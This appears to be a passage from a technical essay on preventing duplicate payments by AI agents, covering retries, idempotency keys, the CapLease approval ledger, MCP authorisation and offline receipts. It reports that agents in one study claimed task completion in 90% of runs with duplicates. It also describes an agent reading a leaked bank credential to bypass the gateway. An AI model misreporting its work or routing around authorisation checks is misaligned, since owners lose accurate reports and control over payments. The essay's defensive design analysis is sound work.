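Li's 0.5% is far below the 58.0% that Xu and colleagues measured after a lost acknowledgement, but they counted repeated proposals, whereas Li counted actions that took effect twice. Li's agents also usually had tools for checking what had happened, and were told to act exactly once. When Li removed that instruction, the duplicate rate after faults that a check could resolve rose from 12% to 22% across six models, mostly because of the weaker ones.

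An agent that checks for a payment before retrying can still pay twice if the original request is delayed. It finds no payment and sends the request again, and then the original arrives. Li proves that no rule based only on checking can avoid this unless the delay has a known limit. Suppose a request times out, and the agent follows a rule that always finishes the job within ten minutes if the request was lost, which it can do only by sending the request again. If the original is instead delayed by 20 minutes, every check in the first ten minutes gives the same answer as if it had been lost, so the agent sends the request again and the supplier gets paid twice.

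If the service documents a limit on the delay, the agent can wait that long and then check. With a fixed delay of 90 seconds, waiting 120 seconds before checking gave the right outcome in 99% of runs. When delays ranged from 40 seconds to two hours, even waiting an hour gave the right outcome in only 84% of runs, and the average run took about 50 minutes.

A check can also do harm if its results are delayed. When an action had taken effect despite a fault, the stronger models duplicated it 31% of the time if they could check only through a delayed listing, compared with 13% if they couldn't check at all. When they had no way to check, they usually asked a simulated human operator, who knew whether the action had taken effect.

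The agent may not tell the owner about a duplicate. In the main experiment, the agent reported that it had completed the task in 90% of the runs with a duplicate.

### Idempotency keys

An idempotency key is an identifier that the caller sends with a request so that the sink can recognise a repeat. When the payment service first receives the key, it makes the payment and stores the key with the result. If the key arrives again, the service returns the stored result without paying. The AWS guidance *REL04-BP04 Make mutating operations idempotent* specifies that the repeated response should be identical to the first, even if the underlying data has since changed. The service should also refuse a known key that arrives with different arguments. Otherwise, an agent that changed the amount from 500 to 550 dollars would receive the receipt for 500 and might mistake it for the new payment's.

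The key handles a case that checking can't, in which the agent retries while the original request is still on its way. If both requests contain the same key, the payment service acts on whichever arrives first and treats the other as a repeat. It does the same if the network delivers one request twice, because both copies contain the key. This works only if the service records the key and makes the payment in one transaction, because a crash between the two could otherwise leave a payment without a recorded key.

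Li also tested a version of the services that accepted a key for every action that wasn't already safe to repeat. The agents attached a key in 98% of the runs with a fault, and the duplicate rate fell from 28% to 4%. The remaining duplicates came from agents that sent the first request without a key or changed the key when they retried, for example by adding "-retry1" to the end. When agents retried delayed requests with the original key, none of the 432 retries caused a duplicate.

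Automatic retries need the same care, because many client libraries resend a request after a timeout without reporting this to the calling program. When Li added this behaviour to services that mostly lacked keys, the share of runs in which every action happened exactly once fell from 72% to 50%.

A changed key makes a retry look like a new request, so a model shouldn't invent the key, but software can calculate it. *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (Mansoor, Phadke and Rana, 2026) hashes the agent's identifier, the type of action, its contents and a time bucket, which is the current time rounded to a fixed interval. With ten-minute buckets, a request sent at 10:09 and its retry at 10:11 would have different keys, and the supplier would get paid twice. A second agent that took over the job would also produce a different key. AWS recommends hashing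 the workflow's identifier, the type of task and the request body. This key stays the same after a pause of any length, but changes if the job restarts under a new workflow identifier.

Both recipes also merge payments that should stay separate. If the owner wants to send the same supplier 500 dollars twice within one bucket or workflow, the second request has the same key as the first, and the service returns the old receipt without paying.

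The sink also cannot keep every key forever. AWS suggests deleting stored results after the period in which retries are likely. An agent restarted after that period can send the original key and still cause a second payment. Recovery software should therefore ask a person to check, and stop retrying, before the sink deletes the key. Support for keys is uneven. *The Idempotency-Key HTTP Header Field* (Jena, Dalal and Tishkin, 2026) proposes a standard way to send a key with a web request, but it is still an IETF working-group draft.

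### One record for each decision

An idempotency key identifies a request. To prevent semantic replay, the key must come from the owner's decision, so that all tokens and retries under that decision share the same key. CapLease, a system that Xu and colleagues propose, does this with a durable record independent of any token.

The record starts from the action, the confirmation event and the budget, which together define the authorisation $\alpha = (\sigma, e_u, b)$. The action's identity has four parts:

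$$\sigma = (P_u, h_c, h_a, R)$$

$P_u$ is the user, $h_c$ and $h_a$ are digests of the canonical operation and its complete arguments, and $R$ is the target. The agent, session and task are stored separately. They restrict who may use the approval and where, but they aren't part of $\sigma$, so an agent can't get a second payment by restarting in a new session or passing the job to another agent. The complete record is

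$$r_\alpha = (\sigma, e_u, b, \chi, t_i, t_e, \nu)$$

where $\chi$ contains those restrictions, $t_i$ and $t_e$ are the start and end of the validity period, and $\nu$ is the record's own identifier. A shared database, the ledger, holds these records. With a budget of one, the transfer goes through these steps:

1. **Issue.** The issuer computes $\sigma$ from the full call and checks that the owner's confirmation covers that action and budget. It then looks for a record with the same $\sigma$ and $e_u$. If there is one, the issuer returns it; otherwise it creates one, with one use in the state Issued. The search and the insertion form a single transaction. The agent receives a signed token that represents the record.
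2. **Prepare.** The verifier checks the token and moves the use from Issued to Prepared, in a step that only one request can win. It also derives the idempotency key.
3. **Call.** The verifier's side sends the transfer to the payment service with the key.
4. **Commit.** The payment service returns a receipt containing the key. The ledger checks it and moves the use to Committed.

The key is

$$k = H(\nu \,\|\, j \,\|\, \mathit{tool})$$

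where $j$ is the number of the use within the budget. It contains neither a time nor an attempt number, so it is the same on every retry.

If the acknowledgement is lost and the agent asks again, the issuer finds the existing record, whose only use is already Prepared. The system resends the call with the same key, and the payment service returns its stored receipt. The ledger then moves the use to Committed, and the agent learns that the supplier has been paid. Refusing the request would also have prevented a second payment, but the agent still wouldn't know that the first had gone through.

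The Prepared state means that the payment may have happened. It is necessary because the ledger and the payment service usually can't update their records in one transaction. With only "unused" and "used" states, a crash could leave the supplier unpaid if the ledger marked the approval as used before calling the payment service, or lead to a second payment if it did so afterwards.

The ledger must also keep each record for as long as the issuer would accept the owner's confirmation. If it deleted the record when the first token expired, the next request would create a new record with a full budget.

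### Three bounds

Xu and colleagues express the protection as three limits. $N_{\text{issue}}$ is the number of uses the issuer makes available under one authorisation, $N_{\text{admit}}$ is the number the verifier allows to start, and $N_{\text{effect}}$ is the number that take effect.

| Bound | Mechanism | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|
| $N_{\text{issue}} \le b$ | One record for each action and confirmation | Equivalent calls give the same $\sigma$, and one decision always has the same $e_u$ |
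| $N_{\text{admit}} \le b$ | Single-step change from Issued to Prepared | All verifiers use one consistent ledger that never returns to an earlier state |
| $N_{\text{effect}} \le b$ | The same key on every attempt | The sink recognises the key and still has it on record |

When all the assumptions hold, the limits form a chain:

$$N_{\text{effect}} \le N_{\text{admit}} \le N_{\text{issue}} \le b$$

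If the payment service ignores keys, the first link breaks. One admitted use can then cause several payments, although the ledger still shows one.

Restoring the ledger from a backup can also break the chain. If an operator restores yesterday's copy, an approval that the agent used this morning returns to the state Issued or disappears. The design also relies on an earlier check of whether the action needs authorisation. When Xu and colleagues labelled tools that change data as read-only, 9,302 of 9,584 test cases ended in an unsafe action.

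### Crashes during the transfer

If the program handling the transfer crashes, the recovery program has only the ledger to go by:

| Moment of the crash | State in the ledger | Has the supplier got the money? | What recovery does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the call | Prepared | No | Sends the call with the key, and the service pays |
| After the payment, before the receipt arrives | Prepared | Yes | Sends the call with the key, and the service returns the first result |
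| After the receipt arrives, before the ledger records it | Prepared | Yes | Sends the call with the key, and the service returns the first result |
| After the ledger records the receipt | Committed | Yes | Nothing |

The recovery program can't determine from the Prepared state whether the payment happened, but sending the call with the same key is correct either way.

Without support for keys, that call pays the supplier again if the crash came after the payment. Xu and colleagues ran this case as a control, and it produced duplicates. The operator then has to risk either paying twice or not paying at all. For actions such as charging a card through a service without keys, AWS recommends running the step at most once, with retries disabled. If the program crashed before the call, the supplier goes unpaid until somebody notices. Mansoor and colleagues would check for the payment first and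 retry only if it is missing. They acknowledge that this leaves a small window for duplicates, but Li's results suggest that the window can be larger.

Recovery can also carry out an outdated decision. Suppose the program crashes in the evening after preparing the transfer but before calling the payment service. The owner sees the bill is still open and pays it by hand. The next morning, the recovery program finds the use in the state Prepared and sends the call. The payment service has never received this key, so it pays the supplier a second time. All three bounds hold, because the agent's approval has led to only one payment. The owner can't prevent this by withdrawing the approval overnight, since CapLease allows revocation only while a use is Issued. The payment service would have to check that the invoice is still open, or the recovery program would have to stop and request confirmation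 once a set time has passed.

### How CapLease performed

Xu and colleagues tested CapLease and several other controls on 282 workflows. Each workflow contained an unauthorised action, a change to an approved action's arguments, a request for a new token after the first was spent, and an attempt to use the same token twice. The table shows how often each control let these through.

| Control | Unauthorised action | Changed arguments | New token for a spent approval | Same token again |
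|---|---|---|---|---|
| Authority check only | 0% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| CapLease's use records only | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Progent, PACT and AIRGuard | 1.1–11.0% | 2.5–17.0% | 100% | 100% |
| SUDP | 0% | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Authority check with CapLease | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Server Ledger | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Progent, PACT and AIRGuard are published systems that decide whether an agent may take an action. They aren't designed to count how often the agent uses that permission, so their 100% rates for repeated use are expected.

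Server Ledger keeps the same records as CapLease and moves each use through the same states, but the agent gets only a reference to the record, and the server makes every check. Server Ledger was exactly as safe as CapLease in all the tests, so the protection comes from the durable record. A token that lists the permission's limits may be convenient when separate services need to read them, but it doesn't make replay any harder.

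The SUDP result needs more care because the test gave each repeated request a new grant under the same confirmation. In SUDP's own protocol, the owner's device signs every grant, so a second grant means a second prompt. The owner will probably refuse if they recognise the transfer, but may approve if they believe that the first attempt failed, and the payment is then made again.

CapLease has the same weakness if the repeated request leads to a new prompt. The owner's second answer is a new confirmation event, so the issuer creates a second record with its own budget. The system should search for earlier records of the same action before it prompts the owner. If it finds one, it can resume that payment, or tell the owner that the outcome of an identical transfer from five minutes ago is unknown.

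The search depends on recognising equivalent calls. Xu and colleagues built 324 pairs of calls with the same effect and 324 pairs with different effects, covering 27 high-risk tools. With canonicalisation rules written for each tool, the share of equivalent pairs that the system treated as different actions fell from 13.9% to 0.9%. It treated none of the pairs with different effects as the same action. A missed match doesn't necessarily cause a second payment, because the issuer also checks that the owner's confirmation covers the exact action. The new call would fail that check, and the agent would have to prompt the owner again for approval.

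Further tests covered concurrency and crashes. Budgets of one, two, five and ten all held across 7,896 cases. In 12,000 runs with processes killed and restarted at twelve different points, no payment happened twice as long as the sink honoured keys. CapLease also completed all the legitimate work in these tests. Issuing, preparing and committing took 0.92 milliseconds on average, and eight workers together handled 4,650 operations a second.

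How the system words a refusal affects whether an agent can still finish its task. On 100 tasks that included an attack, agents safely completed 9 when they got a bare refusal, 37 with structured feedback, and 55 when they also used the reason for the refusal to plan again.

All these figures come from one preprint, whose authors designed CapLease, wrote the test harness and chose the cases. Most results are exactly 0% or 100% because the controls are deterministic, so they show that the prototype follows its rules but not how often duplicates would occur in a real firm. In Li's experiments, retries with an unchanged key never caused duplicates, which independently supports part of the design, but Li didn't test records tied to a confirmation.

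### When the owner wants to pay twice

Suppose the supplier makes two deliveries in one day, each costing 500 dollars, and the owner wants to pay for both with identical transfers. The second request has the same user, operation, arguments and target as the first, so $\sigma$ is the same. To the issuer, it looks exactly like a retry after a lost acknowledgement.

The agent can't settle the matter by stating that the second transfer is intentional, because it might be mistaken or following planted text. The evidence has to come from the owner, in one of two forms:

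| Owner's decision | Records | Keys | Most payments |
|---|---|---|---|
| One confirmation, budget of 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Two confirmations, budget of 1 each | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| One confirmation, budget of 2 | 1 | 2 | 2 |

With a budget of two, the key for the first transfer contains $j = 1$ and the key for the second contains $j = 2$. The payment service therefore makes both transfers but still recognises a retry of either. If the first acknowledgement gets lost, the system should resolve the first use before starting the second. A budget of two must never serve as an allowance for retries, because an owner who wants one payment but grants two uses in case something goes wrong may end up making two payments.

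Each confirmation requires a separate prompt. If the owner taps "approve" twice because the screen is slow, both taps apply to the same prompt and must produce the same $e_u$. If the issuer created a new identifier for each tap, the owner's single decision would result in two payments.

Amazon's engineers had the same problem with virtual machines. AWS's *New Amazon Builders' Library Article* (2021) introduced an article on safe retries by the engineer Malcolm Featonby. The article explains, in a passage a reader copied to the annotation service Hypothesis, that a customer who sends two identical requests may want two machines. Amazon therefore asks the caller to supply an identifier and treats requests as duplicates only if their identifiers match. This works when the caller knows whether it wants a second machine. A language model that supplied the identifier could turn a retry into a new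 order by changing the identifier, as some of Li's agents did, so an agent's identifier should come from the owner's confirmation.

Making the two transfers different is often simpler. If each includes its invoice number, the owner approves two distinct actions, and the payments can't be confused with each other or with a retry. Invoice numbers also help when a policy service approves small payments without asking anyone. In that case there are no human confirmations to count, and if the service treated every request as a new decision, each retry would get its own budget. Tying the decision to the invoice gives all requests for that payment one shared record.

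### A single-use presentation does not reserve the action

Some protocols have single-use steps that are easy to mistake for this protection. *An Authorization Evidence Challenge for High-Risk Agent Actions* (Schrock, 2026), an Internet-Draft, defines AE-CHALLENGE, a message that a service can send when it refuses an action for lack of evidence. For example, the payment service may require an approval no more than five minutes old. Its refusal lists this requirement and contains a nonce and a digest of the action. The agent obtains the approval and presents it with the nonce, which works only once.

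The service marks the nonce as used before it examines the evidence, so a used nonce shows only that the agent tried once to present evidence. The service may have found the approval too old, or it may have accepted it and made the payment. Schrock warns that the single-use rule doesn't reserve the action or ensure that the service admits it only once. Schrock also warns that a timeout is not permission to retry an action that may already have taken effect.

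If the response gets lost after the payment, the agent can't use the nonce again, so it starts over and receives a new challenge. If the owner's approval is still less than five minutes old, the agent can present it with the new nonce. The evidence passes, and the supplier gets another 500 dollars unless a separate record shows that the approval has already been used. The draft limits how many follow-up challenges a service may send automatically, and a new nonce doesn't reset that limit, but payments don't count towards it.

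The same gap exists between two services. If gateways A and B can both admit the transfer, each can issue its own challenge, accept the approval and let the payment through. Schrock states that the protocol doesn't prevent this, and that a gateway should refuse the action or report the outcome as undetermined if it can't establish that no other gateway may admit the action. A shared ledger would let the gateways establish this. Two firms that don't want to share a ledger could instead have the owner's approval name the gateway that may use it.

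## Whether the replay check belongs in the authorisation layer or the tool

Any protection against reuse needs a record of earlier uses. One view is that the authorisation layer should keep this record, and that individual tools shouldn't need their own replay checks. The argument for this view has several premises, some much stronger than others.

### The case for the authorisation layer

A tool can count only the calls it receives, but several tools can share one approval. Suppose the owner approves one reminder to a customer who hasn't paid, by email or text message, whichever works. The agent calls the email tool, gets a timeout, and calls the text-message tool. Each tool has received one call, so a single-use rule inside each tool lets both through, and the customer gets two reminders even though both tools work correctly. If $m$ tools each keep their own count, an approval for $b$ uses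 can be used up to $mb$ times, as with separate verifiers. This problem doesn't arise when an approval names a single tool, as the 500-dollar transfer does.

Reissued tokens are a stronger reason to put the check in the authorisation layer. Xu and colleagues took an issuer that tracked only individual tokens and tested it on all 4,036 repeated requests from their agent runs. It refused every spent token, but signed a new one for every repeated request. A tool that receives the new token finds a valid signature and an unused nonce. The tool could recognise the repeat if both tokens contained the same identifier for the owner's decision, but only the issuer can add that identifier. An issuer that can do so already has a record of the decision, so it can resume the first attempt.

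Many tools also come from other companies, and each company would write its own version of the rule. If an agent uses 20 tools from 20 suppliers, and each supplier independently has a 95% chance of getting the rule right, the chance that all 20 do is $0.95^{20}$, or 36%, and an attacker needs only one that is wrong. The identity service that *Chai* examined failed this way within a single company, because one login path recorded used confirmations and another didn't. A supplier that charges per call also earns money from duplicate calls.

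Finally, withdrawing an approval is simpler with one record. CapLease puts each withdrawal and each attempt to use the approval in order, and whichever comes first takes precedence. Xu and colleagues ran 28,200 races between withdrawal and use, across CapLease and Server Ledger, without a violation. If each of 20 tools keeps its own record, the owner's withdrawal has to reach all 20, and the approval stays usable at each tool until it does. An auditor counting how often the agent used an approval would also have to reconcile 20 logs.

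Xu and colleagues connect their design to complete mediation, the principle that a system must check every access to every object for authority. Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder described it in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975), and were wary of reusing the result of an earlier check because the authority may have changed since. A signed token reuses an earlier check in this way, so the principle is a reason to check the record again when the agent acts.

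But complete mediation doesn't determine which component makes the check. Twenty tools that all consulted one current record would satisfy it. The same paper advises designers to minimise mechanisms that all users share and depend on. A central verifier is such a mechanism, and one bug in it exposes all 20 tools.

### What the Model Context Protocol requires of tools

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is an open standard through which agents call tools, many of them run by other companies. The July 2026 revision of Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026) makes authorisation optional. A server that supports it acts as an OAuth resource server, so it must validate each access token, refuse expired ones, and accept only tokens issued for that server. The client must name the server when it requests a token, a requirement introduced in the protocol's June 2025 revision, according to Tigera's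 *MCP's Auth Hardening*.

These rules stop a token stolen from one server from working at another, but they don't limit how often an agent uses a token at the right server. The client must send its token with every HTTP request, so a server normally receives the same token many times. The token-handling rules include no use count or action digest, so if an agent with permission to make payments sends the same 500-dollar transfer twice, both requests comply.

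Permissions also tend to grow during a task. When a token doesn't cover an action, the server should list the permissions it needs, and the client should normally request a new token that covers both these and its earlier ones. If an agent has permission to read files and then needs to write one, its new token would cover both reading and writing. This suits an assistant that works with many files, but it departs from issuing a separate token for each action.

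The July revision also removed sessions from the protocol. According to Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026), a server that needs to remember something between calls now creates a handle, which the client passes back as an ordinary tool argument. A tool therefore can't tie an approval to an MCP session. It could tie the approval to a handle, but it would have to check who presents the handle, because an agent can copy it into another call or give it to another agent.

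A tool server must not accept or pass on tokens meant for other services. This prevents confusion about whose permission a call uses, but it means that a payment tool needs its own credential to call the bank, which never receives the token that carried the owner's approval. If the bank is to recognise that two requests come from the same decision, the tool has to send an identifier separately, for example as an idempotency key.

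MCP can still be a good standard for controlling access to servers, but a firm can't assume that an MCP-compliant tool has a replay check. This supports keeping the count in the authorisation layer.

### The end-to-end argument

The authorisation layer can record that it allowed a payment, but only the tool has a record of whether the money moved. This objection to putting the replay check in the authorisation layer is an instance of a well-known argument about networks.

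In *End-to-End Arguments in System Design* (1984), Saltzer, David Reed and David Clark asked which jobs a network should do for the programs that use it. In their main example, a file transfer, a disk error or software fault at either end can corrupt the file even if the network delivers every packet perfectly. The programs at the two ends therefore have to check the stored copy whatever checks the network makes, though the network's checks can save time.

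They apply the same reasoning to duplicates. As in Birrell and Nelson's system, a network can discard a second copy of a packet, but only the application can recognise a request the user has resubmitted.

Like the network, an authorisation layer cannot ensure by itself that a payment is made only once. Its record may show one permitted use while the bank has moved the money twice. Xu and colleagues produced this kind of duplicate in a control experiment where the sink ignored idempotency keys, and no improvement to the layer's record would have prevented it.

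The argument also limits what the sink can do, because it places a function where the necessary information is. The sink has the information about whether money has moved, but the issuer has the information about whether the owner agreed to one payment or two. Without the issuer's information, the bank can't distinguish a retry under a new token from a second order. The objection therefore shows that tools need their own check, but the authorisation layer still needs one too. The sink has to recognise a repeated key, and the layer has to make sure that every retry under one decision uses the same key.

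### Crashes between consumption and payment

A gateway that consumes the permission and then calls the bank can crash in between, which leaves the outcome of the payment unknown.

A crash leaves the payments in progress uncertain, and their average number is the payment rate times the length of the gap. With 1,000 payments a day and a gap of 0.2 seconds, the average is 0.0023, so about one crash in 430 leaves a payment uncertain, and the firm can have someone phone the bank. At 500 payments a second with the same gap, each crash leaves about 100 payments uncertain, which is too many to resolve by phone.

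CapLease deals with the gap by recording that an attempt has begun and retrying it with the same key. A sink can also close the gap by consuming the permission and making the change in one transaction. The objection still applies to sinks that can do neither, such as a mail server that sends whatever it receives or a robot arm that has no record of its last movement. For these, the designer has to choose in advance whether to risk a duplicate or an omission. Moving the check from the authorisation layer into the tool doesn't avoid this choice, because the tool can crash too.

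### Other routes to the tool

Suppose a firm's gateway checks every token, but a developer has left the bank's access key in a settings file. A coding agent that can run shell commands could read the key and use it to make payments directly through the bank, and the gateway would not count them.

This is a realistic concern for tools that run on the agent's own machine. MCP's authorisation rules cover servers reached over HTTP. A local server that communicates through standard input and output should instead take its credentials from the environment, the settings the operating system passes to a program. An agent with a shell under the same user account may be able to read those credentials.

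Schrock (2026), in *Authorization Receipts for High-Risk Agent Actions*, another Internet-Draft, distinguishes three kinds of deployment by how hard they are to bypass:

| Deployment | Who makes the check | Who can get around it |
|---|---|---|
| Verified execution | The system that carries out the action, such as a payment switch | Only someone who controls that system |
| Gated middleware | A layer between the agent and the credential | An operator who can change the layer's code |
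| Evidence only | Nobody, since receipts serve only for later audit | Anyone |

Schrock requires each deployment to declare its kind and forbids marketing claims that go beyond it. He says the draft's reference implementation doesn't produce this declaration yet.

A firm can answer most of the objection by giving the tool's credential only to the gateway, as SUDP gives it only to the custodian. An agent that finds another route then has no credential to present. But this doesn't cover people who use other routes legitimately. If the owner has already paid an invoice by hand on the bank's website, only the sink, or whichever service keeps the invoice, can stop a recovered agent from paying it again.

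Santos-Grueiro's guarantee for commit-time authorisation doesn't cover effects that bypass the sink, and any such guarantee needs the same exclusion. The objection therefore counts against relying on a gateway alone, but not against keeping the number of permitted uses in one place.

### Delay and outages

A central record adds a step to every call. With CapLease, 95% of operations finished within 1.41 milliseconds. But Xu and colleagues used SQLite, a database that runs inside the program that uses it, so this figure probably leaves out network delay. Between continents, that delay can be far longer than 1.41 milliseconds.

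Outages matter more, because the agent can't pay when either the payment service or the record is down. If each is available 99.9% of the time and they fail independently, both are available 99.8% of the time, and the hours in a year when the agent can't pay rise from about 9 to about 18. Letting payments through while the record is down would avoid this, but then anyone able to overload the record could switch off the replay check.

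The objection is much weaker because replay protection needs one record for each decision, not a single global record. The system never has to compare the approvals for two unrelated payments. A company can keep records of its European decisions in Frankfurt and its American ones in Virginia, as long as each decision is recorded in only one place. An outage in Frankfurt then stops only the European payments. A spending limit shared by both regions is harder to enforce, because the company has to keep it in one place or divide it between them in advance.

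The check also isn't necessary for every action an agent takes. Xu and colleagues apply theirs only to actions that a policy marks as high-risk. Reading a file twice does no harm, so an agent can keep reading files while the record is unavailable. For payments, a delay of a few milliseconds and an occasional pause seem acceptable. A controller that adjusts a motor 1,000 times a second can't wait for a remote check on every adjustment, so its permission has to cover a period or a range of settings.

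### Robots and drones without a connection

A drone out of radio contact can't consult a central record, so it needs its permissions before it leaves. Suppose a farmer approves ten spraying runs and has three drones. The authorisation layer can divide the approval into shares of four, three and three, as it would between an agent and its sub-agents, and subtract all ten from the central budget before take-off. The limit of ten holds as long as no drone exceeds its share. Each drone acts as its own verifier and sink. It should subtract a run from its stored count before it starts spraying, so that a power failure can't restore a run it has already made. Drones that save their state only at an orderly shutdown, as the PX4 manual describes for timestamps, would lose the new count if someone pulled out the battery.

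Dividing the budget has drawbacks. If a drone with three unused runs crashes in a ditch, no other drone can take them over until its permission expires, even if the field needs spraying. The farmer also can't withdraw permission from a drone that is out of contact, so if it starts to rain when the drone has four runs left, it may make all four. A smaller share or an earlier expiry reduces this risk, but then the drone has to return more often.

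So the objection holds against a central check at the moment of use. The authorisation layer still sets the number of runs and allocates them, and the drone subtracts each run from its own share.

### Why an offline receipt can't prove that an approval is unspent

A disconnected device cannot tell from a signed document alone whether anyone has used the approval elsewhere, although Schrock originally promised something close to this ability in the draft.

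An authorisation receipt contains the full action, the approver's signature over a digest of it, and a note that an executor has consumed the approval. The signed data also includes a nonce and a validity period. A log records the receipt, which includes a Merkle proof, a short list of hashes that anyone can use to confirm that the log contains the entry. A verifier with the right public keys can check everything offline.

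In June 2026, Schrock stated that a verifier could confirm offline that an authorised human had approved an action "exactly once". The August version withdraws this claim and states that offline verification doesn't rule out replay elsewhere. According to that version, preventing replay requires an online record at the executor, which must check and consume the approval in one step. The one-use guarantee now applies only among executors that share such a record.

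The reason for the correction applies to every offline check. Suppose gateways A and B can both make the transfer, and they keep separate records. The verdict of an offline check is a function of the receipt $r$ and the trusted keys $K$ that the verifier already has:

$$\text{verdict} = V(r, K)$$

When B pays the supplier, neither $r$ nor $K$ changes at A, so the check at A returns the same result whether or not B has paid. Better cryptography wouldn't help, because the check's inputs don't include that fact.

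The Merkle proof doesn't supply it either. It shows that one entry is in one log, but doesn't rule out another entry in a different log. Even a complete copy of every log made at noon wouldn't show whether B paid at 12:05.

Schrock also reports a test with a symbolic model, in which software searches for attacks on an idealised version of the protocol. Without the consumption step, the software found that the same receipt could be replayed. With the step included, it proved that each execution has its own consumption. The proof covers the idealised protocol, not a real payment service.

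An offline check is enough when an approval names one executor and that executor keeps its own count. The August draft requires the signed data to name the intended recipient, and each verifier must compare this with its own configured identifier. Drone 3 will therefore reject an approval made out to drone 2, and drone 2 can check for replays against its own count. If several machines share an identifier, they again need a shared record.

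### Three arrangements compared

The objections suggest three ways to connect the authorisation layer to a payment tool.

A gateway checks the token, consumes one use of the approval, and forwards the call with a credential that the agent doesn't have. This arrangement is the easiest to introduce for third-party tools because their suppliers may not have to change anything.

Alternatively, the tool checks each call with the issuer before acting, as in Xu and colleagues' Server Ledger. The issuer has to consume the use in the same step as it responds, or two tools that check at the same moment could both get approval. The tool should also send an identifier with each request so that, if the response is lost, it can retry without consuming another use.

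The remaining option is the short-lived reservation from commit-time authorisation, which the sink consumes in the same transaction as the payment.

| What happens | Gateway | Tool asks the issuer | Reservation |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent asks again under a spent decision | Refuses, or resumes the first attempt | Same | Same |
| The agent calls the tool directly | Payment goes ahead if the agent has a credential | Tool asks the issuer, which refuses | Sink refuses without a reservation |
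| A crash follows consumption | Outcome uncertain; retry with the same key | Outcome uncertain; retry with the same key | Consumption and payment both happen, or neither does |
| The issuer's record is unreachable | Payments stop | Payments stop | Existing reservations work until they expire |
| The owner withdraws the approval | Takes effect unless the gateway has consumed the use | Takes effect unless the issuer has already answered | Takes effect once any reservation has expired |
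| The supplier's extra work | Little, apart from support for keys | A call to the issuer before each action | A check inside the payment transaction |

The first row assumes that the issuer keeps a record for each decision. Without one, the agent can get a second token or reservation in all three arrangements.

Reservations also help when an acknowledgement goes missing. Li proved that looking for an earlier payment can't determine whether to retry unless the delay has a known limit. The reservation provides that limit, which was 5 seconds in the earlier example of a one-second reservation. If the issuer waits that long and then finds no payment in the sink's records, no payment can follow under that reservation, and the issuer can safely create another. This works only if the sink checks the expiry in the same step as it makes the payment and its records are up to date.

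The reservation is therefore the best of the three for actions where a duplicate would be harmful and the sink's owner is willing to change its software. A firm whose bank won't change its software can use a gateway and send an idempotency key. Checking with the issuer suits a firm that writes its own tools, since the same developers can make sure every tool does so.

### Who should do what

The arguments support a split between counting permissions and recognising effects.

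| Duty | Component | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Give each decision an identity and a number of uses | Issuer | It receives the owner's confirmation |
| Resume an earlier attempt instead of granting a second | Issuer | Tools can't connect two tokens without its help |
| Count uses across tools, sub-agents and devices | Shared record in the authorisation layer | Each tool receives only its own calls |
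| Record withdrawals and put them in order with uses | Shared record in the authorisation layer | Separate records can disagree |
| State which calls are equivalent | Tool's developer writes the rule, and the issuer applies it | The answer depends on what each field means |
| Pass the decision's key on unchanged | Tool | The sink never receives the agent's token |
| Recognise a repeated key and return the first result | Sink | It has the result |
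| Check the expiry and current facts when acting | Sink | It makes the change |

This table lists no duties for the agent. A well-behaved agent saves time by reusing its keys and asking before it retries, but the limit on payments shouldn't depend on the agent behaving well.

The authorisation layer can't fully make up for a receiving system that doesn't recognise repeated keys, so a firm that can accept neither duplicate nor missed payments needs a supplier whose system does recognise them.

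The split matters less when one service does everything. Santos-Grueiro found that sinks that made all the checks themselves were as safe as those that used separate software to choose a valid justification. If one service handles all of an agent's payments and also receives the owner's confirmations, it can hold the entire record. It is then also the issuer and the verifier, and its operator must keep a record for each decision as well as for each request.
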